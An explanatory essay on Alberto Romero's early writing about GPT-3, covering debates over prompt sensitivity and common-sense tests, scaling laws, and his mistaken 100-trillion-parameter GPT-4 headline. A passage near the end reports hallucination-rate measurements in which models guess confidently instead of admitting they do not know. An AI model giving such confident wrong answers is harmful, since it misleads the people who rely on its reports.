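# Alberto Romero's early writing on GPT-3, language models and their limits

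## GPT-3 and why Romero left the AI industry before writing about it

Alberto Romero is a Spanish writer on artificial intelligence. From about the start of 2021 to mid-2022, he published essays on the self-publishing platform Medium and in Towards Data Science, which Medium then hosted. Many were about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020, and the models that followed it. In June 2022 he moved to his own newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. He began writing about AI as a disappointed former employee of an AI company, and he explained his disappointment in an April 2021 essay that he later criticized.

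### GPT-3

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

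GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on web pages, Wikipedia and books. Li estimated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that the training would take 355 years of processor time and cost $4.6 million even at the lowest cloud prices.

Few-shot learning set GPT-3 apart. The model could do a new task after a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives it. Romero illustrates this in *A Complete Overview of GPT-3* (2021) with a prompt that pairs "I love you" with "Te quiero" and "I have a lot of work" with "Tengo mucho trabajo." A third English sentence follows, with a blank beside it that GPT-3 fills in with Spanish. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically to translate, and the model's parameters don't change while it processes the examples.

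In July 2020 OpenAI opened a test version of its API, an interface that let outside developers send prompts to GPT-3 and get text back. Early users soon used GPT-3 to write web-page code and an imaginary interview with Marcus Aurelius.

### From aerospace engineering to Medium

Romero earned a degree in aerospace engineering. In late 2017 he took online courses by Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, two well-known teachers of neural networks, and in 2018 he started his first job, at an AI startup. He describes this at the start of the 2021 essay, which survives in a Korean translation, *내가 AI 업계를 떠난 이유 5가지*.

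The Spanish startup was trying to build a real-time translator between sign language and speech or text. Romero described the attempt in 2024, when he republished the essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, and wrote that his bosses had no idea what AI could or couldn't do. Even in 2024 he was not sure that such a translator existed, though he would have bet it was possible by then. The company was heading for bankruptcy when it laid him off in late 2020.

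Romero writes in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Year One* that he spent a year and a half on Medium before starting the newsletter, which puts his first Medium pieces around the turn of 2021. He began writing about GPT-3 in 2021. He now introduces himself to the newsletter's subscribers as "a writer who once tried to be an engineer."

Romero published "5 Reasons Why I Left the AI Industry" in April 2021. The title suggests that he resigned, and the essay doesn't mention that he was laid off. Its five reasons therefore explain why he didn't look for another job in AI more than how his first one ended. He based them on about three years at one struggling company, and he came to see that narrow experience as a problem.

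### The five reasons, with his comments of 2024

For the republication Romero set the old text in block quotes and answered it in italics, passage by passage.

Romero began in 2021 by writing about AI hype. The computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth had predicted in 1984 that AI would replace experts in law, medicine and finance, which had not happened. Romero recalled the "AI winters," the periods when disappointed funders pulled out of the field. He quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), who had said that current techniques "can only carry us so far." He also quoted Hinton, who had said that his view was to "throw it all away and start again." Romero concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, was not going to happen anytime soon.

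In 2024 Romero gave up about half of this. He compared the two quotations with the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just written that deep learning got predictably better with scale, and Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" holds that learning and search with more computation beat hand-engineered solutions. Altman and Sutton, he now wrote, "have been more accurate." He kept his forecast that AGI wasn't close and that deep learning wasn't enough by itself. To support this, he drew on the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, rather than as skill itself. By that standard even o1, the 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, was "still not it." Romero had objected in 2021 to what AI couldn't do, but by 2024 he granted much of the performance and objected to how the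 models achieved it.

His next reason was that AI loses its magic when seen from the inside. He had entered the field hoping for machines with common sense, but found people collecting, cleaning and labeling data, "All for a model to say: It's a cat." He thought the field had lost its ambition and that companies used the term AI to sell products. He withdrew most of this in The Algorithmic Bridge, calling the section "more of a tantrum out of broken expectations than anything else." He wrote that the joke about data reflected his role in a failed startup, and that the top laboratories were now more ambitious than ever. He did not withdraw his criticism that many companies adopt AI mindlessly.

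He was bothered for a different reason that everyone could now do AI. With free software such as TensorFlow and Keras, a person who couldn't program could build a working model in a month without understanding anything that went on inside it. His complaint was about whether the work was satisfying, so no later result could refute it. In 2024 he commented, "I was gatekeeping. In a way." He stood by the scientist's preference for understanding, but added that fulfillment depends on the employer. Work at the big laboratories looked exciting to him, but he wrote that he had been one of the millions of engineers at mediocre mid-sized firms whose dissatisfaction AI barely concealed.

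Romero gave the widest range of support for the claim that AGI may never come. He cited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers without a body, a childhood or a culture could not acquire intelligence. He also cited Yann LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. They said machines lacked common sense and would have to learn without labels, as children do. Romero himself doubted that anyone could separate human intelligence from the subjective experience of being human.

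The passage on learning without labels was less prescient than Romero suggested in 2024, when he wrote "Prescient" next to it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 without labels a year before the essay, by having it predict the next word, which the text itself supplies.

In 2024 Romero reversed his 2021 heading on AGI, writing "Yes, we will achieve AGI," though he didn't know how or when. He saw no barrier in principle and, if he remembered correctly, hadn't seen one in 2021 either: "I was playing the devil's advocate." That is a believable explanation for the word "never", but it fits the rest of the section badly, because there he wrote in his own voice that AGI was nowhere near and that his interest in AI had "notably diminished" as a result. He had also said he might come back once AGI was on the horizon. In 2024 he could see it more clearly than he had expected, though perhaps not clearly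 enough to come back.

### The argument from the brain

Romero's last reason for leaving was that AI researchers had forgotten about the brain. A neuron in the brain sends spikes, short electrical pulses that all have the same voltage, so the information is in their timing and frequency. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs one number, whose size carries all the information. Romero called the two "the exact opposite" of each other and argued that such a basic difference makes everything built on top differ too. He pointed to neuromorphic computing, the attempt to build hardware with brain-like structures, as one way to close the gap.

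The description is right that ordinary artificial neurons leave out timing. It is less right about frequency, because modelers have long treated an artificial neuron's output as a stand-in for how fast a real one fires. The larger weakness is that a difference in how two systems' basic parts work doesn't show that the difference matters for what the systems can do. Showing that would require an example of an ability that depends on spike timing and that numbers cannot reproduce, and Romero gave none.

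Romero also argued that a computer needs huge amounts of data to recognize the simplest object, "whereas a kid only needs to see one dog" to recognize the rest. This is the stronger of his two arguments, since it concerns measurable behavior. But GPT-3 already complicated it when he wrote. The model could learn a task from two or three examples, though only after training on far more text than any person could read. A child also has an inherited visual system and months of looking at the world before seeing that one dog.

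This is the reason Romero defended most firmly in 2024. He thought the argument still stood because current AI was "more an alien intelligence than a primitive form of ours." He called the demand to rethink everything with the brain as guide "a bit extreme" but "directionally correct." But he conceded that AI models were no longer "very, very stupid," a phrase he had borrowed in 2021, and that it had been his own mistake to believe work in AI would teach him about the mind.

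Romero ended the 2021 section with Hinton's claim that the only way to get AI to work was to compute the way the brain does. He also quoted Hinton's later change of mind. By 2024, Hinton had said that after fifty years he no longer really believed that a more brain-like AI would work better.

### "Stupid software" and the evidence of 2026

In the 2021 essay, Romero wrote that the field had settled for "stupid software that knows how to do extremely specific tasks very well," a claim specific enough to check.

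That was already doubtful in April 2021. It fits a classifier that labels photographs of cats, roughly the kind of system he describes, but not GPT-3, which was eleven months old and isn't mentioned in the essay. In his overview of GPT-3 that year, he wrote that most deep learning systems do a single task and that GPT-3 was different. He also judged that the "bigger is better" side had won this round of the debate over how to reach AGI.

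By late 2026 the sentence is wrong about the leading models. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November and added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

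The figures for single models are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that METR has few very long tasks, and that for many of those its staff guess the human time instead of measuring it. Her example was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours. But even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 represents an afternoon of skilled programming, so "stupid" is a poor description of software that can do that work.

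METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a defender of the 2021 sentence could still say that programming is one specialty. A result in mathematics makes that harder to maintain. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post on their theory of computation blog. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose exponent grows only as n·log log n/√(log n). Divided by n, that exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, and the hypothesis fails. Researchers had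 used the hypothesis since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard.

The algorithm gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, and P versus NP, the central open question of the field, remains open. The AI also fails at most of what it tries. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out in *Open No More* that the 372 open problems for which OpenAI released solutions earlier that month were under 10% of the problems it had given the model.

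Such low expectations were not limited to disillusioned engineers. Lance Fortnow noted in a 2022 article that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and that an AI that could fill in and verify the details of his informal proofs was a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

The models' abilities are uneven, so a weaker form of Romero's charge still holds. Programs can check code and formal proofs, so developers can train models on them by rewarding success. Models do worse on tasks that are harder to check. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

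Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a related objection using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated that, for an 80% chance of success, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times Google's. He objects to extrapolating to messy daily work, and his numbers are compatible with METR's results on its own tasks. Neither finding shows that models are still limited to the "extremely specific tasks" of 2021, since a model that is mediocre at judging philosophy and excellent at programming still does both.

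This leaves open whether AI needs to learn from neuroscience, but it counts against a view Romero attributed to "some" in 2021, that AI in its existing form would soon reach its ceiling. Deep learning continued for five more years without spiking neurons, and no ceiling appeared where he had expected one. Many researchers who think AI is still missing something look for it outside the brain. Scientific American reported that most of those asked thought neural networks would need a heavy dose of symbolic AI, the older approach built on explicit rules and logic. Romero's readers were more inclined to agree with him. When he returned to the subject in The Algorithmic Bridge (2022), one reader hoped for a paradigm shift in which neuroscience, AI and cognitive psychology would converge.

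METR's measurements also don't address the comparison between the child and the computer. METR measures how long a task takes a person and whether a model can do it, but not how much text the model needed before it could do the task, which was the point of Romero's example of the dog.

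## Does a wrong answer show what GPT-3 cannot do?

*A Complete Overview of GPT-3*, the longest of Romero's early essays, appeared in Towards Data Science in 2021, in March or later, since it quotes an article from that month. Romero explains how the GPT models work, collects early users' experiments and the excitement around them, and describes dangers such as biased output and fake news. He then turns to GPT-3's critics and the people who answered them. Much of their dispute is about method. A silly answer from GPT-3 may come from a flaw in the model or in the prompt, and the two sides disagreed about what such an answer proves.

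### The toaster and the pencil

Kevin Lacker, whom Romero introduces as chief technology officer of the software company Parse, put common-sense questions to GPT-3 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. The model correctly answered that an elephant and a toaster are each heavier than a mouse, but then answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. It also said that a foot has two eyes and that 9,099 comes just before 10,000. A reader discussing the post on the forum Tildes was surprised that nobody could build some transitivity into such a model, so that it could order objects by weight from pairs it already had right.

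Before asking the same question, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 three solved comparisons: a house and a mouse, a tea kettle and a cat, and the ocean and a piece of dust. GPT-3 then chose the toaster ten times out of ten. To address the counting errors, he changed settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. GPT-3 then put 9,999 before 10,000, though Gwern noted that it became more likely to be off by a factor of ten as the numbers grew.

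The order of the objects in Lacker's questions may explain the mistake. The heavier object comes second in four of his five weight questions, all except the toaster question, and GPT-3 named the second object every time. If the earlier questions and answers were still in the prompt, the model may have continued the pattern, which would make the error a product of few-shot learning. Gwern's examples avoid this pattern, because the heavier object comes first, then second, then first.

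Gwern's own result is also inconclusive. Ten right answers out of ten to a question with two options are unlikely to be luck, since random guessing would produce them once in 1,024 attempts. But a model that favored whichever object came first would also have scored ten out of ten. Swapping the toaster and the pencil would have tested for this, but the run that Romero reproduces doesn't include the swap.

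### Why inability is hard to prove

Gwern's rule was that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means running a prompt and reading the output. He gave the rule in a July 2020 tweet, which a commenter copied into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion. His reason was that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. The entrepreneur Arram Sabeti made the same argument that month in *GPT-3* (2020), a post on his blog, arr.am. He wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. To show how much wording matters, he had GPT-3 write story openings from four slightly different prompts, five times each.

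One successful prompt is enough to show that GPT-3 can do a task, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are around 10^470 prompts of just one hundred tokens. A critic who has tried fifty of them has confirmed very little, and a defender of GPT-3 can always ask the critic to try another.

A single success would in theory refute the claim that GPT-3 cannot do a task, but people can argue about what counts as a success. The prompt may reveal part of the answer, or the model may have seen the problem during training. The blogger Nutanc complained that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 didn't distinguish learning a task from remembering it, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen terms that left that question open. Amanda Askell, a research scientist at OpenAI, tried to avoid the problem in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a 2020 collection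 of short essays edited by the philosopher Annette Zimmermann. Askell made up a language, "Roish," that GPT-3 was very unlikely to have seen, and the model learned its rule from the prompt. Even so, she had started to doubt that anyone could easily distinguish generalizing to a new task from combining things already seen.

Romero accepts Gwern's rule and writes that he "proved" it. He also agrees with Gwern that critics should check their prompts and settings and try several strategies before they say what a model can't do.

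### The grape juice

Gary Marcus and his New York University colleague Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had a reply to this argument in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. They gave GPT-3 the beginning of a story in which you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." According to Marcus and Davis, GPT-3 wrote this because such words often follow sentences like the ones in the story, and it had not inferred anything about whether the mixture was safe.

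Marcus and Davis knew that a better prompt could fix this, and they printed one. It introduces a set of questions about dangerous and harmless mixtures, repeats the story and offers two answers. GPT-3 then chose "safe." They objected that users can't know in advance which wording will work. The correct answer is also weak evidence of ability, because the new prompt identifies safety as the issue and a blind guess between the two options would be right half the time. Romero mentions the longer prompt but not that it was multiple choice.

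The article rests on a small number of tests. OpenAI had put off Marcus and Davis's requests for access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay (Romero calls him David) ran the prompts. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, nearly all of them at two different settings. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Romero wrote that he would have liked to know this ratio, although he linked to the list that contains it.

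It wouldn't have helped him much, because the authors rightly call the numbers "essentially meaningless." They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game powered by a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those the game handled well, without keeping a record.

The list is more useful for comparing single tests. In one story, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. With the temperature at zero, where the model always picks the most probable continuation, GPT-3 wrote that the door was sawn in half. At Summers-Stay's preferred settings, it wrote that the table was taken apart, which counted as a success. In another story, a character stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 produced a sensible continuation at zero but nonsense at the other settings. The magazine article prints only the failure in each case.

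These pairs support Gwern's claim that settings could cause failures, since changing the settings turned a failure into a success with the same prompt. They also support the critics, because a user who saw only one of the two answers would have had no warning that other settings could change it. The pairs show that the critics had tried two combinations of settings, contrary to Gwern's charge, repeated by Romero, that they hadn't adjusted them at all. However, the critics gave the model no solved examples first.

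The list also contains better evidence for the authors' explanation of the grape juice than the article does. They had also given GPT-3 the same story with bleach in place of the grape juice. At temperature zero, the person who drank bleach ended up in the hospital and the person who drank grape juice died. GPT-3's ending apparently depended more on the shape of the story than on the liquid.

This answer is somewhat excusable for a model that continues text, since stories usually mention a failed sniff test for a reason. Scott Alexander made a similar defense in *My Bet*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. GPT-3 had continued a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, with a statement that the speaker was fluent in Spanish, but Marcus expected English. Alexander pointed out that Americans don't usually tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he made clear that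 he was asking about the person's most likely first language, the model answered English.

### What later versions changed

Critics' examples soon went out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a philosophy PhD student, gave GPT-3 the examples Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failures. It handled them all well, and he concluded in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* that it had some common sense and some understanding, though less than an adult. In 2022 Scott Alexander repeated the exercise on Astral Codex Ten, giving a newer GPT-3 the six failures from the magazine article. Four answers were clearly right, including the one about grape juice. Alexander concluded that Marcus might still be right that these models lacked something essential, but that none of his examples had identified it.

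*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. Davis and Marcus reran 80 prompts, including ones that GPT-3 had passed. The newer version succeeded on 50%, against 45% in 2020, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. Some answers had become worse. For six frogs on a log, minus two, plus three, GPT-3 gave the correct answer of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Its new answer to the juice prompt was that the drink would taste poor but "probably be fine," which Davis and Marcus marked as flawed.

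Their point about selection is sound, and it also applies, to a lesser degree, to their own 2020 list, which they had filtered for failures on AI Dungeon. These small tests provide little evidence of how fast the models were improving in general, but they do show that a particular wrong answer is a poor guide to what the next version will do.

### Ability and reliability

Gwern was arguing about GPT-3's ability, and Marcus and Davis mainly about its reliability. The model's success rate can vary with the wording of a question. Gwern was concerned with the rate for the best wording, but a user depends on the average over the wordings people actually try. If people try ten wordings equally often, and one always works while the other nine never do, the best rate is 100% and the average is 10%. Both figures can be right about the same model.

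GPT-3's success rate with the best wording is less useful than it sounds, because finding that wording usually requires knowing the answer. Gwern could tell that his prompt worked because he knew that toasters are heavier than pencils. Someone who asks GPT-3 a question because they don't know the answer can't check it that way.

Marcus and Davis went further, concluding that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more," but unreliable answers don't establish that. As Askell pointed out, a model may know how to do a task and still not understand what the prompt is asking for. Romero sides with Marcus and Davis, writing that good prompting wouldn't matter so much if GPT-3 understood the world. His argument has some force. Wording affects people's answers too, but few adults would get the toaster question wrong because of the order of the objects in earlier questions.

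Romero is inconsistent about what errors show. Before presenting Gwern's defense, he calls it a weak argument to judge the system by its failures on some examples. He later finds Marcus and Davis's use of failures fair, because "finding errors should be enough" to assess the limits of a system like GPT-3. He finally concludes that if prompts can always be improved, there is no real argument for or against the system. That conclusion goes too far, because researchers can collect the wordings that people use, run them many times and count the errors, even if they can't search every prompt for the best one.

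### Knowing when it is wrong

Unreliable answers would be less of a problem if GPT-3 could recognize its own mistakes. Romero thought this unlikely, since even people can't tell they are wrong when they feel sure. He wrote that GPT-3 had "no way of stopping itself" and warned about what its unchecked text would do to the internet.

*A Complete Overview of GPT-3* already contained evidence that a wrong answer does not show what GPT-3 cannot do. Nick Cammarata had found that GPT-3 could answer absurd questions with "Yo be real" if the prompt allowed for uncertainty. Gwern argued that GPT-3 seldom writes "I don't know" because it imitates human writing, where the phrase is rare.

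Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, now measures something close to what Romero had in mind. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions. The "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, instead of saying that it doesn't know, on the questions it can't answer correctly. In September 2026 the company reported rates of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In October it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

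Argon's 4% shows that a language model can decline to answer nearly every time it doesn't know a fact, so Romero was too pessimistic. But stronger models don't automatically do this. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than GPT-6 Astra but guesses more. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right, and a model could lower it by declining whenever it was slightly unsure. It also doesn't cover mistakes in everyday reasoning, like the one about the juice.

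### Can text alone give understanding?

Some critics thought that better answers could never show understanding, because a system that has only text can't understand anything. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text contains the form of language, which is words in a certain order, and that meaning connects those words to something outside the text. A system trained only on form therefore has nothing from which to learn the connection. Romero compares such a system to a person who has lived in isolation with only books to read, and who knows a great deal but can't connect it to any experience.

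Romero then objects, in brackets, that people also know the world only through the form of the signals that reach their senses, so the argument could apply to them too. He calls this the symbol grounding problem, though the term usually refers to the broader question of how symbols get their meaning at all, and sets it aside as out of scope. The objection deserved more space, because if patterns of input can never yield meaning, human understanding is unexplained too. A defender of Bender and Koller needs some other difference between people and GPT-3, and the obvious one is action. A child can push a cup and see what happens, while GPT-3 received a fixed set of texts that it could not act on.

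The philosophers Romero quotes next do rely on action. Hubert Dreyfus argued that much human knowledge is tacit. People can ride a bicycle, for example, without being able to explain how. Romero infers that no amount of reading could pass on such knowledge, and in his own voice he calls the result an "impassable gap" between machines and people. He seems to have forgotten his aside. One of his two examples of tacit knowledge, learning a language, is also badly chosen. Speakers can't state most of the rules they follow, yet GPT-3 picked up enough of them from text that Marcus and Davis called its syntax "perfectly fluent." A learner can acquire a skill that nobody can put into words if it sees enough examples. The bicycle remains a good example of tacit knowledge because text, though full of examples of grammar, contains none of the feeling of balancing.

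Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues that understanding is a labor and can't occur in a single act. People maintain their sense of the world over a lifetime and with others, while GPT-3 starts afresh with each text. Her example was a GPT-3 essay on whether AI can be conscious, which reversed its position every few sentences. She expected the next, more powerful version to fail in the same way.

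This prediction about behavior has held up badly, since the models that METR tests in 2026 can keep to one goal through tasks that take skilled people many hours. Her claim about shared life doesn't depend on the prediction, but without the prediction it is hard to say what observation would count against her claim. A commenter on the collection objected instead that several contributors seemed to treat GPT-3's processing as mindless without much argument. The commenter wrote that GPT-3 builds many internal representations of each word and its relations to the rest of the text in order to predict the next word, and that researchers still understood these representations poorly.

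Romero quotes David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, for the opposite view. Chalmers saw in GPT-3 "a potential mindless path to AGI." He reasoned that the training only analyzes statistics of language, but doing that really well takes some general intelligence, so better prediction might bring more of it. Romero puts the remark in his section on hype, which makes Chalmers look more enthusiastic than he was. Chalmers wrote in the essay Romero quotes that human-level AGI was probably still decades away. He also doubted that GPT-3 understood anything, because it never connects its words to perception and action. This was close to Vallor's view, but unlike Vallor he thought developers might be able to combine language models with other mechanisms that would make up for the models' limitations.

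### The limits of the testers

Romero mostly reports what others think in this debate, and he ends by telling readers that it is their turn to decide. The idea he develops most himself is that test results depend on how well people use a model as well as on the model itself, so people can easily underestimate it. He imagines a GPT-4 orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3. Finding its boundaries might be impossible, and he asks whether anyone could then trust it or conclude anything about its intelligence.

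The argument is mostly sound when it is about the best a model can do. The highest score testers have found is a minimum, and a cleverer tester may get a higher one. The exception is when that score was lucky, since someone who tries many prompts a few times each will sometimes get a good score by chance. But trust in a model depends more on how it does in ordinary use, which testers can estimate from ordinary prompts, however powerful the model is.

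Romero also expected the tester's skill to matter more as models became more powerful. The little evidence from 2022 suggests the opposite. Davis and Marcus found the newer GPT-3 much less variable than the old one. When they and Alexander separately gave it a story about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, the first fifteen words of its two answers were almost identical.

Models eventually became too capable for some of their tests, as Romero had feared, but a lack of good prompts wasn't the main reason. METR had too few very long tasks.

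## Model size and the forecasts about GPT-4

In June 2021 Romero published an article on Wu Dao 2.0, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Google's Switch Transformer had passed a trillion parameters at the start of the year. *Trillions of Parameters*, a review of 2021 from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, said "bigger is better" had grown from a tendency into a principle.

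Comparing Wu Dao 2.0 and Switch Transformer with GPT-3 overstated the growth in model size. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, while the other two were mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. Romero's forecasts about GPT-4 later went wrong because of the same distinction.

### The 100-trillion claim

In August 2021, Will Knight reported in the Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* that the startup Cerebras had hardware that could run a model with 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told him, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that GPT-4 wouldn't be ready for several years.

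Romero knew as soon as he read this that it was "a banger." On 11 September, Towards Data Science published his *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters*, with "500 times the size of GPT-3" as the rest of the claim in its title. He quoted Feldman word for word, but in his own text he made the claim firmer by changing "will be about" to "will have," and brought it nearer by changing "several years" to "a few years." Romero pointed out both changes in an apology, *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, which he wrote for The Algorithmic Bridge between ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4's in March 2023. He added that Feldman may have meant some later model, since nobody would call a year and a half "several years."

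The apology omits the best reason for doubt, which is that Feldman was selling hardware for enormous models. An analyst told Knight that the equipment made sense only for training "the very largest models." Sam Altman, who had invested in Cerebras, said in the same article that much more progress was possible on existing hardware.

Altman soon contradicted the number in a question-and-answer session for readers of Astral Codex Ten. *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021) had announced the session for 5 September. Romero remembers the denial as coming soon after his article, but these dates put it six days earlier. He may have heard about it later. Altman had asked the participants not to pass on what he said, and Romero kept quiet for seven months.

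The request for discretion is a weak excuse, because the denial was already public. A participant had posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, and the news site The Decoder used it for an article, *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future*, which reported that OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters. The summary was then taken down at Altman's request. Romero could also have fixed his own wording without revealing anything, since he only needed to add "about" and Feldman's name to the title.

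He published the correction in April 2022, in *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It*. He wrote that GPT-4 would not have the 100 trillion parameters he had "hypothesized in a previous article." That article's title had stated the figure as a certainty, with the words "will have." He also added a notice to the old article, but on 1 November 2022 a personal blog reposted its title and opening without the notice.

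By Romero's count, the original article got about 100,000 views on Medium, mostly through Google, and his April correction got about 200,000. Images showing a small GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 reached far more people. They spread fastest after ChatGPT came out, when two of them got 5 million views on Twitter. In January 2023, Altman called the rumor mill "a ridiculous thing" and said he didn't know where it all came from, Fortune (2023) reported. He also called the 100-trillion figure "complete bullshit," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the image.

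Romero held himself at least partly responsible for these images, because his article had been the only source besides Wired. There is some evidence for this, since another newsletter writer admitted under the apology to repeating the figure, possibly after reading Romero, and had since corrected three posts. But the images may have an earlier origin. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* episode of March 2023, Fridman said the "big purple circle" came from a talk he gave when GPT-3 was released. He had compared GPT-3's parameters with the synapses of the human brain, and had carelessly said "GPT-4" when he meant some future version.

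Both accounts can be true. Fridman may have supplied the picture, while what looked like inside information came from Feldman through Knight and Romero. Romero probably blames himself too much for creating the images and not enough for the seven months.

He also answered a reader who had complained about a different article that "you spend a lot of time building up the hype before deflating it." Romero replied that debunking works better in language that reaches many people, and that nobody would read him if he wrote only about boring topics. That is a fair defense of writing about GPT-4, but not of the 100-trillion title. Building up a claim before deflating it works for people who read both parts, but here the deflation came seven months later in another article. He also seems not to have needed the hype, since by his own numbers the April article got twice the views with a much plainer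 title, though interest in GPT-4 had grown by then.

### From Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla

In the April article, Romero also described what he expected of GPT-4. He argued mainly that companies had begun to reject the "larger is better" dogma. He based this on two studies of scaling laws, formulas that link a model's error to its size, training data and computation.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error falls smoothly as its size, training data or computation grows. They concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of computation was to train a very large model on a modest amount of data. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and most large models after GPT-3 were trained on about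 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, whatever their size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind after training more than 400 models. They fitted the error L to a formula with three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because language is partly unpredictable. The A term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the remaining term is the penalty for too little data. Making the model larger shrinks only the A term, so with 300 billion tokens, adding parameters to a huge model soon helps little. For ten times the computation, the best balance was to increase parameters and tokens by about 3.2 times each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the rule of thumb as 20 tokens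 per parameter.

To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%.

Romero explains the disagreement wrongly. He writes that Kaplan's team hadn't factored in the number of training tokens, but the amount of data was one of the three quantities in their law. The problem was how they measured its effect. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, falls during training according to a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some of their measurements partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A model measured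 then does worse than it would on a schedule planned to end at that point, so short runs looked less effective than they are. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

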